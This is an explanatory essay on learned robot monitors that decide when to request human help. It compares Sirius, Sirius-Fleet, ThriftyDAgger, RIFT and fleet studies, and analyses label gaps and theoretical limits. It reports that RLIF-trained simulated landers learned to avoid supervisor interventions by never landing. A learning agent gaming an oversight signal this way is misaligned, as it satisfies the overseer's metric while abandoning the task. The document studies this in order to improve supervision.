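The trials ran for three rounds, with retraining on all the data after each one. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded when the robot could ask for help. The Sirius monitor has no figure for round 1 because a person watched throughout.

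| Task | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | Sirius monitor | – | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 86.6 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Threading (simulated) | Sirius monitor | – | 93.2 | 98.7 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Coffee-pod packing (physical) | Sirius monitor | – | 83.5 | 92.5 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 23.1 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Gear assembly (physical) | Sirius monitor | – | 80.0 | 82.9 |
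| | ThriftyDAgger | 44.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

The largest gap in round 3 was on coffee pods, where the Sirius monitor reached 92.5 percent and ThriftyDAgger reached 57.5 percent. The paper's summary gives a 40 percent advantage on physical robots, which matches the average ratio between the two methods in round 3. The average difference is 24 percentage points.

These scores depend on the policy as well as the monitor. Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions the same for both methods, but each policy learned from its own runs, and the Sirius policy benefited from a fully supervised first round. Two other baselines allow a cleaner comparison because they used data collected with the Sirius monitor. MoMaRT asks for help when a network reconstructs the camera image poorly, while PATO uses disagreement within an ensemble and the spread of predicted futures. The Sirius monitor still did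 better with the same data. In round 3 of the simulated tasks, 98.7 and 100 percent of its runs succeeded, compared with 70 to 87.5 percent for the two baselines.

When a person watched every run of the original Sirius, all the coffee-pod runs succeeded. With the monitor deciding when to call the person, 7.5 percent of the coffee-pod runs failed in the last round. On the gear task, about one run in six failed.

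Liu and colleagues ran the round 3 policy for the two simulated tasks with only the OOD test, only the classifier, and both. Success was highest with both. In their examples, the OOD test detected broadly unfamiliar scenes, and the classifier detected small errors at delicate points of a familiar task. Part of the gain may come from more human help, since a robot that asks when either test gives a warning may ask more often than one with a single test.

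### How closely the monitor matches a supervisor

Liu and colleagues ran a second test to see whether the requests came when a person would have stepped in, which task success does not show. An operator watched whole runs and intervened whenever the situation seemed unsafe. The researchers then applied each monitor to the recordings, so all the monitors were tested on the same runs and their requests could not affect what happened.

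The main score is the *overlap*, or intersection over union. It is the number of steps that both the person and the monitor marked as failing, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. A score of 1 means they marked exactly the same steps, and 0 means they marked none in common.

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the person's marks cover steps 61 to 80. Here are three monitors with the same score:

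| Steps the monitor flags | Flagged by both | Flagged by either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 70 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 71 to 90 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 21 to 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |

The monitor in the top row calls the person 10 steps early, which is probably ideal. The middle one calls 10 steps late, perhaps after the cup has broken. The bottom one calls 40 steps early, so the person watches the robot work normally for a while and may look away again. A monitor that flagged only steps 61 to 67 would call the person exactly on time, but it would score 0.35, which is hardly better.

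The real scores were these:

| Task | Sirius monitor | ThriftyDAgger | MoMaRT | PATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.279 | 0.153 | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| Threading | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| Coffee-pod packing | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| Gear assembly | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.120 |

The Sirius monitor scores higher than the others on every task, as expected, since only it learned from people's interventions. Its scores are still low. If the person and the monitor had marked equal numbers of steps, an overlap of 0.205 would mean that about a third of the steps each marked were also marked by the other, and 0.317 would mean a little under half.

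A second score averages the time between each intervention and the nearest predicted failure, and between each predicted failure and the nearest intervention. On the physical tasks, the Sirius monitor averaged 23.5 steps for gears and 37.7 for coffee pods, or roughly 3 and 5 seconds at the original robot's pace. ThriftyDAgger averaged 32.2 and 76.5 steps. On nut assembly, the two averages were close, at 89.1 and 94.7 steps.

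Some of the mismatch may come from the person's marks. If two people each mark a 15-step segment, but one starts 7 steps (about a second) later, the segments share 8 of 22 steps, an overlap of only 0.36. One operator marked all the runs of a task, so it is hard to tell how far 0.317 is from the best score a monitor could reach.

Task success can be high even when overlap is low, because the person supplies the rest of the judgement. Suppose the policy succeeds alone in 80 of 100 runs, and the monitor calls the person in time in 15 of the other 20. If the person rescues all 15, the team succeeds in 95 runs. This figure does not depend on whether the monitor flags the right number of steps or how often it calls the person unnecessarily. Late requests also did limited harm in these trials, because the tasks were slow and, as Liu and colleagues point out, an operator could undo most mistakes.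 They could do more harm in driving, where a car that asks for help 3 seconds late may already have hit something.

Overlap with human judgement therefore measures how well a monitor imitates a supervisor, and only indirectly how useful its requests for help are. It also combines misses and false alarms in one number, but a designer needs to know them separately to choose a threshold.

### Sirius-Fleet: one world model for many tasks

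The 2023 monitor learns its dynamics model for a single task. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to several robots doing many tasks. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, uses a *visual world model*, a network trained on recordings of many robot tasks to predict how a scene will develop. One part compresses each camera image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from which a second part must rebuild the image, so the embedding has to keep the fine detail that delicate tasks depend on. A third part predicts future embeddings from past ones.

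The world model is trained once, before the robots start work, and then stays fixed. It predicts from past images, not from the action the policy proposes, whereas the 2023 monitor runs the current policy inside its model. If a policy has learned to slow down near the shelf edge, the world model may keep predicting the movement in its training data until the new behaviour appears in recent images.

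Each task has its own classifier and OOD test, both of which use the shared embeddings. The classifier has the same three classes as before and takes about an hour and a half to train. Liu and colleagues give it new labels from the latest round of work so that it will follow the operators' current view of what is risky. The OOD test groups the embeddings of past runs into clusters and measures the distance from a predicted situation to the nearest cluster centre.

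The clusters draw on all the data gathered so far, while the 2023 test compared each situation only with human demonstrations. A scene can therefore become familiar just because the robot has passed through it. If the robot carries the cup over a pan of hot oil ten times without an accident, those ten runs help define what counts as normal.

The threshold for the OOD test changes with the robot's performance. Let p be the share of steps that people control. Sirius-Fleet calculates a percentile θ from it and flags a situation if its distance is greater than θ percent of the distances in a validation set. The printed formula is

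θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2p)

On this reading, the test would request attention most often for the robots that needed the least help. It would flag 22.5 percent of situations like those in the validation set if there were no interventions (θ = 77.5), and about 5.5 percent if a person were in control all the time (θ ≈ 94.5).

Liu and colleagues describe the opposite, loosening the boundary for tasks that go well and tightening it for tasks that go badly. The figure that accompanies the formula has the robot's share of control, 1 − p, on its horizontal axis. With 1 − p in the exponent, the formula would match their description, so the printed version probably contains a slip. If people control one step in ten, the printed formula gives a θ of 82.3, and the test would flag about 18 percent of ordinary situations. With the corrected exponent, θ is 94.2 and the test would flag about 6 percent.

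The corrected rule also has a weakness. Under it, a low share of interventions counts as a sign of a good policy, but the share also falls when the monitor misses failures and doesn't call anyone. The threshold would then loosen, and the monitor would miss more failures. The formula limits this effect because θ never rises above 95.2.

Sirius-Fleet's trials covered 12 simulated household tasks, such as opening doors and turning off taps, and 10 physical ones, such as putting bread on a plate. The trials ran for three rounds, and people again had to watch all of the first round. With help available, the robots succeeded in more than 95 percent of runs on average, in both the simulated and physical trials. Liu and colleagues also report that their predictors were more accurate than the baselines and saved more human effort.

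On the project page, Liu and colleagues compare the two predictors and conclude, as they did in 2023, that they complement each other. The classifier detects failures similar to those people marked before, and the OOD test detects new scenes. If a hazard is absent from the record, whether the robot asks for help therefore depends mostly on the OOD test, as it does on the novelty score in ThriftyDAgger. The page also shows runs that failed despite both the monitor and the person.

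### Other uses of intervention labels

Later researchers have used takeover records in several ways, not all of which lead to a request for help. *MILE* (2025) models how a person decides to intervene. It assumes the operator predicts whether the robot may fail, without seeing the robot's next action. The model is meant to help the policy learn more from each takeover.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) trains a classifier directly on the gate column, which is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. During each takeover, the robot's policy keeps proposing actions that are not carried out, and the system records the difference between the person's action and the proposed one. A second network learns to predict this difference. Later, when the classifier predicts an intervention, the robot adds the predicted correction to its own action and carries on, so the person doesn't have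 to step in. This saves effort if the situation resembles an earlier takeover. But if the classifier mistakes a new danger for an old one, the robot applies the old correction without alerting anyone.

Recent results confirm that such moments are hard to predict. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses as a baseline a failure predictor that takes two successive frames from two cameras. Its F1 score, which combines the share of interventions caught with the share of warnings that were right, was 0.33 for inserting a computer memory module and 0.25 for folding a towel. According to the paper, the predictor is unreliable when failures are hard to see. An F1 score F corresponds to an overlap of F/(2 − F), so these scores correspond to overlaps of 0.20 and 0.14. A similar conversion gives an overlap of about 0.16 for the best model that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted to their eight participants. The tasks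 and labels differ, but all three overlaps are at or below the bottom of the Sirius monitor's range.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does not use takeovers at all. It trains simple linear models, using only demonstrations, to estimate the robot's progress from the internal activity of large policies that follow written instructions. It then flags runs that depart from the expected progress. Unlike Reward-DAgger, this method needs no second large model to monitor the robot, and nobody has to supervise a first round to produce labels.

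### Learning from what the help achieved

A takeover label records that a person intervened, but not whether the intervention helped. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train on the outcome of the help instead. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground, and when it gets stuck, a person can help by placing a waypoint on the map. The system learns from logged runs when a request is likely to help, so it comes closest of these methods to predicting benefit.

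At each step, the robot can continue or ask. The rewards are as follows:

- The robot gets +1 if the explored area has grown since the last step and −1 if it has not.
- If it asks and the person's help leads to progress, it gets 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the newly explored area. If the help leads nowhere, it gets −1.
- If it asks and nobody responds, it gets +1 if it stays stuck, since the request was justified, and −1 if it gets going by itself.

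For successful help, the reward starts at about 6 and approaches 11 as Δ grows. If Δ is measured in square metres, the reward is already 10.9 at Δ = 5. The reward therefore depends mostly on whether the help worked, and little on how much it achieved.

A network learns the long-term value of asking for help and of continuing alone. Two more outputs predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. The robot doesn't use these predictions to decide whether to ask, but training the network to make them alongside the value estimates improved the results. The data came from 134 simulated runs, with extra interventions generated by a model of how 27 earlier participants had placed their waypoints.

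A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have freed itself without help. Jiang and colleagues checked this by replaying 40 situations from closely matched starting conditions, once with help and once without. With help, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average (95 percent interval 6.5 to 9.0). Help therefore increased exploration on average in these situations, although the training labels do not measure this benefit directly.

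In simulation, the learned rule was compared with three others:

| Rule for asking | Area explored, expert-like help | Area explored, novice-like help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on movement and progress | 199.0 m² | 189.7 m² |
| Limits on the two predicted outcomes | 218.6 m² | 205.4 m² |
| One-step rule (LinUCB) | 224.3 m² | 205.8 m² |
| Learned long-term values | 232.0 m² | 217.0 m² |

The one-step rule used the same data and rewards but considered only the immediate reward. Its lower scores fit Joshi and colleagues' finding that a gate should take later steps into account, though the margin here is small.

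Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking pictures of objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions. The robot explored 678 square metres on average with the learned rule, 596 with fixed limits and 569 with no requests at all. It asked for help 10.7 times per session under the learned rule and 17.0 times under the fixed limits, and participants rated their workload lowest with the learned rule. Only 63 percent of requests under the learned rule and 47 percent under the fixed limits led to an intervention and then to progress.

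The reward contains no penalty for damage, so a robot that makes steady progress towards a steep drop gets +1 at every step until it falls. The training method may also discourage requests for help in unfamiliar places. To avoid overconfidence, it lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. Where the log contains few requests, it lowers the estimated value of asking, so the robot will tend to continue.

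The physical study cannot show how serious this is. Jiang and colleagues say their logs do not allow a reliable comparison by type of failure, so it is unknown which types the learned rule detected.

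## Observation of operators and fleets: what the records leave out

A danger leads to a takeover only if an operator is watching, notices it, decides it is worth acting on, and reaches the controls in time. Suppose an operator watches 90 percent of the time, notices 90 percent of the dangers that arise then, and acts in time on 90 percent of those. The log will show a takeover for about 73 percent of the dangers. The other 27 percent will look like normal operation, and a monitor trained on the log will learn to treat them as normal.

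### Reaction delay

In Sirius, Liu and colleagues label the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover as failing, because their operator took about two seconds on average to react. They note that the right number depends on how fast the person reacts. The table shows how the labels change with the person's reaction time if the rule stays at 15 actions and the robot takes 7.5 actions a second.

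| Time from mistake to takeover | Robot actions in that time (rounded) | Good actions labelled failing | Bad actions labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 23 | 0 | 8 |

When the operator is fast, Sirius discards seven good actions as it retrains the policy, which wastes only a little data. A slow operator is worse, because the policy then learns to imitate eight bad actions. A slow operator is also worse for a monitor, which learns that the eight mislabelled actions are normal, although they come right at the start of the mistake, when a request for help would be most useful. Both errors can occur in many takeovers even when the average is two seconds.

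The cup record shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If the person had taken over at step 9 instead of step 7, the three-step pre-intervention segment would cover steps 6 to 8. Steps 4 and 5, where the cup begins to tilt, would count as normal.

The number 15 also doesn't transfer from one robot to another. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* act 30 times a second, so 15 actions take half a second, and a two-second delay spans 60 actions.

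Operators sometimes take over before the robot makes a mistake. In Sirius, the operator stepped in when the robot had done something undesirable or was about to. If the operator acts early, the 15 actions before the takeover may all be fine.

A delay can also affect the end of a record. In the last stage of the fleet study, operators marked each run as a success or a failure. To find the cause of a failure, the system analyses up to three seconds of the run, leaving out the last third of a second in case the operator marked it late. That allowance is a sixth of the one in Sirius, and it covers a simpler task, since the operator has to recognise a failure that has already happened rather than predict one.

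### Operators with different limits

Liu and colleagues used one operator for each Sirius task and warn that the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. For Sirius-Fleet, Liu and colleagues used five operators and call for larger studies of how differences between people affect the monitor and the policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues graded corrections from eight participants, who differed in how often their actions improved on the robot's.

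Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a supervisor's caution with a single number, B. Their simulated supervisor knows the best action in every situation and how much reward each action will lead to in the long run. It stops the robot if

value of the best action − value of the robot's action > B

A cautious supervisor has a lower B than a tolerant one. Suppose one of the robot's actions tilts the cup slightly and lowers the expected reward by 2 points, while another pushes the cup against the shelf edge and lowers it by 6. A supervisor with B = 1 stops both actions, and one with B = 5 stops only the second.

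Suppose these two supervisors take turns on the same robot, and a classifier trains on their combined log. The slight tilt leads to a takeover in half of the cases, so an accurate classifier gives it a score of about 0.5. The Sirius monitor of 2023 counted a step as failing only if the score was above 0.6. With that threshold, the robot would never ask for help with a slight tilt, although one of its two supervisors would stop it every time. If the cautious supervisor worked 70 percent of the shifts, the score would be about 0.7 and the robot would always ask, so its caution would depend on the staff rota. Recording who was on duty would at least let a designer see the disagreement and choose which standard the robot should follow.

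One operator's standard for intervening can also change. Liu and colleagues expect operators to intervene differently as the policy improves, and the Sirius-Fleet classifier adapts because it retrains on the latest labels. This is sensible if operators relax because the robot has become more reliable. But they may also relax because nothing has gone wrong for a week, and the takeover labels alone do not distinguish the two cases, so the classifier will adapt in both.

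### How much an intervention reveals

Some researchers use the decision to intervene as a training signal. Pronovost and colleagues point out that HG-DAgger learns from the person's actions but not from when the person intervened. They credit Spencer and colleagues (2020) with observing that a robot trained this way may learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them. Spencer and colleagues use both the person's actions and the decision to intervene, as does *MILE*.

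A simpler approach penalises the robot for each intervention and trains it to avoid the penalty. Pronovost and colleagues examine when this works. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in situation s. Each policy encounters situations and takes actions in certain proportions, d(s, a), with later steps counting slightly less. Its intervention rate is

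I(d) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

Many policies may share the lowest possible intervention rate. The set of all achievable proportions is a many-sided shape, and because I(d) is linear in d, the policies with the lowest rate form one of its faces, which can be a single point. The *informativeness* of the supervisor's interventions depends on how much the policies on this face differ in true task reward. If the best and worst of them earn nearly the same reward, avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task.

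At one extreme, a supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best action, so only the best behaviour avoids interventions altogether. At the other, a supervisor intervenes only for one bad action in one situation, so almost any behaviour avoids intervention, including doing nothing. If the operator steps in only when the cup hits the shelf edge, a robot that holds the cup still 20 cm away will never trigger a takeover, but it will never put the cup on the shelf either.

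Pronovost and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated moon lander. The supervisor stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that learns only from the intervention penalty, avoided interventions by staying away from the ground. Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and subtracts two penalties at each step:

penalty = φ(s, a) + ω · (difference between the new policy and the original one in s)

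The weight ω is small, 0.001 for the lander, and mainly breaks ties between policies that avoid interventions equally well, in favour of those closest to the original. The RIFT lander learned to land. Both landers had learned to avoid interventions, so both would have looked successful by intervention rate alone.

They also made the simulated supervisor less reliable. The table shows the share of landings that succeeded without a supervisor after training. The RLIF figures are uncertain by up to 0.25 in either direction.

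| Fault in the supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Intervention 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Intervention 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for intervention | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of those steps | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stops 98% of runs of typical length without reason | 0.43 | 0.78 |

RIFT's good results depend heavily on the policy it starts from. When Pronovost and colleagues started with a policy trained only to avoid interventions, which landed nearly half the time, RIFT hardly improved on it. They did not test human supervisors, because it is hard to control precisely when people intervene.

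The simulated misses are also much milder than human inattention, because the simulated supervisor misses each step at random, independently of the others. If a dangerous descent lasts 20 steps, a person who is looking at something else misses all of them, but a simulated supervisor that misses each step with a probability of 90 percent still has an 88 percent chance of intervening at least once.

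Both methods learn how to act, but the analysis also applies to a classifier that learns when to ask for help. If operators intervened only when the cup hit the shelf edge, the log contains no examples of other problems, so nothing in it would train the classifier to ask for help when the robot holds the cup still for ten minutes.

### One person, three robots

People look away more when they have several robots to watch. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once on the ring-and-cylinder task from their ThriftyDAgger trials, in sessions of 350 time steps. With the three robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help, and if several robots needed help at the same time, they waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants had no game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to take over.

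| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Robot actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | 834.4 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 700.7 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 719.2 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 793.2 | 33.0 |

Participants completed 80 percent more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and intervened less often, while also playing a game that the HG-DAgger sessions left out. They reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to monitor several robots at once. But the robots' requests for help alone do not explain the gain in completed tasks, since LazyDAgger also relies on them and participants completed only 5.1 tasks with it.

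An earlier result on the same task gives a rough idea of how much divided attention reduces the number of completed runs. During training with HG-DAgger, a person who knew the task well watched a single robot and completed all 83 runs, at about 117 steps each. Three robots working at that pace would complete about nine runs in 350 steps. The participants completed 5.1, although their lack of experience probably accounts for part of the gap.

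With HG-DAgger, the participants controlled a robot for 198 of the 350 steps on average. During those steps, the other two robots worked on their own and together took between 378 and 396 actions, nearly half of the 834 robot actions in the session. The log records all of these actions with a gate value of 0, the same value it gives to actions that somebody was watching closely. A participant who was lowering a ring onto a cylinder may have glanced at the other robots, but could not have taken over a second one without leaving the first.

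Robot gating leaves a different gap in the records. With ThriftyDAgger, participants were supposed to play cards unless a robot asked for help, so the absence of a takeover meant only that the robot had not asked. Robots also waited for the participant for about 77 robot-steps per session, or 7 percent of the total. The simulated ring stayed in place during the wait, but a physical object might have slipped or fallen.

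### When no intervention means "safe"

A label is *selective* if people record it for only some cases, and their choice of cases is related to what the label would be. Takeover logs have this problem. A takeover shows that somebody saw a reason to act, but the absence of one is evidence of safety only if somebody was watching, could recognise the danger, and was free to respond.

Suppose 50 of a robot's 1,000 runs are dangerous. An attentive operator steps in during 45 of them, so 5 of the 955 runs without a takeover are dangerous, or about one in 190. An operator watching several robots steps in during only 20 of the 50, so 30 of the 980 runs without a takeover are dangerous, or about one in 33. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but the share of dangerous runs among those without a takeover is about six times as high with the second operator. The second log also shows fewer than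 half as many takeovers, so the robot appears to have improved.

A better log would record the operator's attention as well as control. For example, the system could record which robot's camera view was open on the operator's screen and whether the operator was steering another robot at the time. Steps that nobody was watching would then count as "unknown" instead of "safe", and developers could leave them out of the classifier's training data. The log would still be imperfect, since an operator can look at a screen without paying attention.

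Attentive operators can also miss a danger that is hard to see. If the cup has a hairline crack that doesn't show up on camera, even the most careful remote operator will let the robot carry on. Until one breaks, every uneventful run will add to the evidence that such cups are safe.

### How a monitor affects the labels of the next one

A monitor that decides when people watch also affects which labels they can provide. In Sirius-Fleet, after the first round, people watch only when the monitor calls them, and their takeovers train the next classifier. A failure that the monitor doesn't predict will probably happen with nobody watching, so no one takes over. Under the labelling rule, the robot's steps in that run count as normal operation.

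The invented example below follows a robot that does 1,000 runs per round and never improves. In each round, the object slips in 60 runs and slowly becomes wedged in 40. The monitor catches 90 percent of the slips, which are easy to detect. Wedging is harder to detect, and the first monitor catches half of those runs.

| Round | Slips: takeover / missed | Wedging: takeover / missed | Total takeovers | Total missed |
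|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (people watch everything) | 60 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 (first monitor) | 54 / 6 | 20 / 20 | 74 | 26 |
| 3 (second monitor) | 54 / 6 | 10 / 30 | 64 | 36 |

The second monitor trains on the labels from round 2, which include 20 runs in which wedging led to a takeover and 20 in which it counted as normal. These mixed examples make the monitor less sensitive to wedging, and the table uses an assumed catch rate of one quarter. By round 3, takeovers have fallen by 36 percent, while missed failures have risen from 0 to 36. If the designers judge the robot by how often operators take over, they will conclude that it needs less supervision.

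Several things can slow or stop this process. An operator who responds to a false alarm may happen to see an object becoming wedged. A robot that really improves will have fewer failures to miss. Sirius-Fleet's separate novelty test may also catch some cases the classifier misses. It groups past situations without using takeover labels, but its threshold depends on the share of steps that people control, so a drop in takeovers can loosen this test too. Average success with help stayed above 95 percent in the Sirius-Fleet trials, which gives no sign of a rapid decline. But the trials had only three rounds, and an average over many tasks could hide one type of failure becoming more common.

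A simple safeguard is to continue training on the labels from the fully watched first round. Another is to record how every run ended, so that a failure without a takeover is counted as a miss. The outcome record only catches failures that are visible in the outcome, so a robot that nearly hits someone and then completes its task will still count as a success.

People could also watch some runs chosen at random, whatever the monitor predicts. If there are no false alarms in round 3, the monitor raises no alarm in 936 runs. If people watch a random tenth of these, they will see about 94 runs and, on average, 3 or 4 of the 36 missed failures. Each failure they see would count ten times in training or in an estimate of the miss rate. Unlike ordinary takeovers, random checks meet the conditions that make this weighting valid. With so few failures in the sample, though, the estimate is rough and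 could easily come out at 20 or 50 missed failures instead of 36.

### A fleet of 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports on takeovers in a much larger group of robots. Its two-armed robots did five tasks, such as arranging flowers, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The policies learned first from human demonstrations, then from takeovers with HG-DAgger, and finally from the fleet's own successful runs. Average success was 36.3 percent after the first stage, 81.0 percent after the second and 97.3 percent after the third.

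In the second stage, adding robots helped only up to a point. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, so larger fleets produced more data, but the gains levelled off for phone packing and for a task that involved plugging in a charger. For stool assembly, success fell when the fleet grew further. The researchers suggest that people's limited capacity to monitor and intervene may be one reason, along with changes in the data. The limited-capacity explanation fits the user study with three robots, but the researchers did not test it.

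On the three harder tasks, training on takeovers from a single robot could leave the policy worse than it was after training on the demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

The rules for using the takeovers leave out more of what happened:

- Because the system stores only successful runs, it loses every takeover that could not save the task. The dangers that are hardest to recover from may therefore be missing altogether.
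- In general, a human action becomes a training example only if the person stayed in control for the next full second. A quick nudge that prevented an accident usually leaves nothing to imitate.
- The examples that the system skips at the start of each takeover may show the person hesitating or moving abruptly.
- In each training update, the system skips the examples that the policy fits worst, if their error is above a set limit. The researchers acknowledge that a large error does not prove that the person acted wrongly.

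These rules make sense for training a policy, which should not copy hesitation or failed rescues. But they also remove evidence that is useful for learning when to ask for help. A correction that the policy fits badly may be a clumsy movement, but it may also be a good response to a rare situation.

The third stage had no takeovers. During the largest run, 96 robots packed phones from 10:37 to 18:30, with a break for lunch. Operators reset the scene, monitored safety and marked each run as a success or a failure. The robots did not decide when to ask for help, so the study provides no evidence about learned requests in a large fleet. Software handled faults such as a crashed control process by checking whether each process still responded, a rule that was engineered rather than learned from interventions.

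The success and failure labels could still be useful for a gate. The robot carried on alone to the end of each run, so training a risk score on these runs would not require guessing what would have happened without human help.

Even these labels depend on a convention about how long a robot may go without progress. In the test trials, a robot failed the phone and flower tasks if it made no real progress for more than 8 seconds, while the limit for stool assembly was 25 seconds.

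The study also compared the robots with people. Six operators controlled the robots remotely, and each attempted every task 20 times.

| Task | Robot after takeover training | Human operators | Robot after fleet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger and placing the phone | 60.0% | 71.7% | 97.5% |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of all five tasks | 81.0% | 80.6% | 97.3% |

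On the charger task, the operators were nearly 12 points better than the robot after the second stage and nearly 26 points worse after the third. A gate trained on takeovers from the second stage would therefore be out of date after the third, and would keep making the robot ask for help from people it now outperforms. These figures are for whole tasks, so they don't show who would do better once something has gone wrong. A person may be slower at packing a phone but still be the best choice for freeing a jammed lid.

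### Driverless cars and remote help

Driverless cars that request remote help use robot gating on public roads. When a car is unsure about something, it contacts a person, who may answer a question instead of taking control. Requests from Waymo's cars reportedly surged during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

A power cut is a hard case for any such system because it affects many cars at once. Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. That makes 250 requests an hour, which keeps about four people busy, so a staff of ten is more than enough. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car asks for help at ten junctions an hour. Now 5,000 requests arrive each hour and the staff can answer only 600, so the queue grows by 4,400 an hour. Each request may be reasonable by itself, but most of the cars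 will get no answer in time, and a car that stops in a junction to wait can block everyone else.

The benefit of asking for help depends on whether somebody is free to respond. On ordinary days, requests arrive one by one and get quick answers, so a gate trained on a record of those days would have no examples of requests made when nobody was free.

The surge does not show whether the cars had learned from past interventions when to ask. A hand-written rule to ask at dark traffic lights could have caused it, and so could a learned novelty score that rises at the same junctions. The event is therefore evidence about the capacity to answer requests, but not about how well learned requests work.

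Remote operators can also give wrong answers. Suppose a car asks whether it may pass a stopped bus, and an operator who hasn't noticed the children behind the bus answers yes. If no child steps out, the log contains a request, a prompt answer and an uneventful drive. A system that treats the answer as correct will learn that the situation was safe, and perhaps that the car did not need to ask. Someone would have to review the video to correct the label, but nobody has a reason to review an uneventful drive.

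## What theory can promise about hazards absent from the record

Neither better labels nor theory can add dangers that never came up while the log was running. Theory can, however, establish which assumptions would make up for their absence and exactly what the published guarantees cover.

### Where the data stop

If no episode in the record took place above a pan of hot oil, the record can't show whether the robot should ask for help there. Two workplaces could differ only in what happens above the pan. In the first, a person would steer the cup safely round it and the robot would not, so the robot should ask for help. In the second, the robot manages as well as a person, and a request would waste the operator's time. Because the pan never appears in the record, both workplaces produce the same logs with the same probabilities, however long recording continues under the same conditions.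 A learning method therefore builds the same gate for both, and the gate is wrong in one of them. If the gate instead asks at random, with probability q above the pan, it errs with probability 1 − q in the first workplace and q in the second, so its error probability is at least one half in one of them.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a stronger result for learned representations. If a representation beats a constant guess in some new environment, it does worse than a constant guess in infinitely many others. The proof builds a bad environment by putting nearly all the probability on one input that never appeared in training and could have any label.

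Some assumption therefore has to connect the old conditions to the new ones. A common one is *covariate shift*, the assumption that situations may become more or less frequent but the right decision in each stays the same. Covariate shift alone is not enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem under which no amount of labelled data from the old environment makes up for having no sample from the new one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) states that success depends on similarities between the two distributions.

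*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) discusses one measure of similarity, the *weight ratio*. Each kind of situation has a ratio, which is its share of the old data divided by its share of the new, and the weight ratio is the smallest of these. If glass shelves make up 1 percent of the record and 10 percent of the new job, their ratio is 0.1, and a robot can still learn about them from the record, given enough data. The ratio for the hot oil is 0 because it never appears in the record.

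Learning to defer has the same gap. Suppose a classifier reports 95 percent confidence on a new kind of input but is right only 30 percent of the time, while the expert is right 85 percent of the time. The optimal rule compares the true accuracies and defers, but the trained system compares its reported 95 percent with the expert's 85 percent and keeps the case. This can happen even if the system's confidence was perfectly calibrated on the record, because that calibration is an average over familiar inputs. The system would also have to guess the expert's accuracy, since the record contains no expert answers to such inputs.

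### Three ways to miss a hazard

A gate observes the world through sensors, uses a network to turn the observation into features, and checks whether a score computed from those features crosses a threshold. Information about a hazard can be lost at any of these steps.

The robot's sensors may not register the hazard. Let o(s) be the observation in state s, and let G be a gate that decides whether to ask for help using only observations. If o(s₁) = o(s₂), then G(o(s₁)) = G(o(s₂)), so the gate must make the same decision in both states, even if only one contains the hazard. The same holds for a gate with memory when two histories have identical observations. If the gate decides at random, the probability of asking is the same in both cases.

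The cup with a hairline crack is such a case. If the gate asks for help with probability q, it misses a cracked cup with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm over a sound one with probability q, so the two error rates add up to 1. With 10 cracked cups among 5,000, a gate that catches an average of nine must ask for help with an average of 4,500 cups. Better training can't improve this tradeoff. The robot needs another sensor, or help from someone who can inspect the cup directly.

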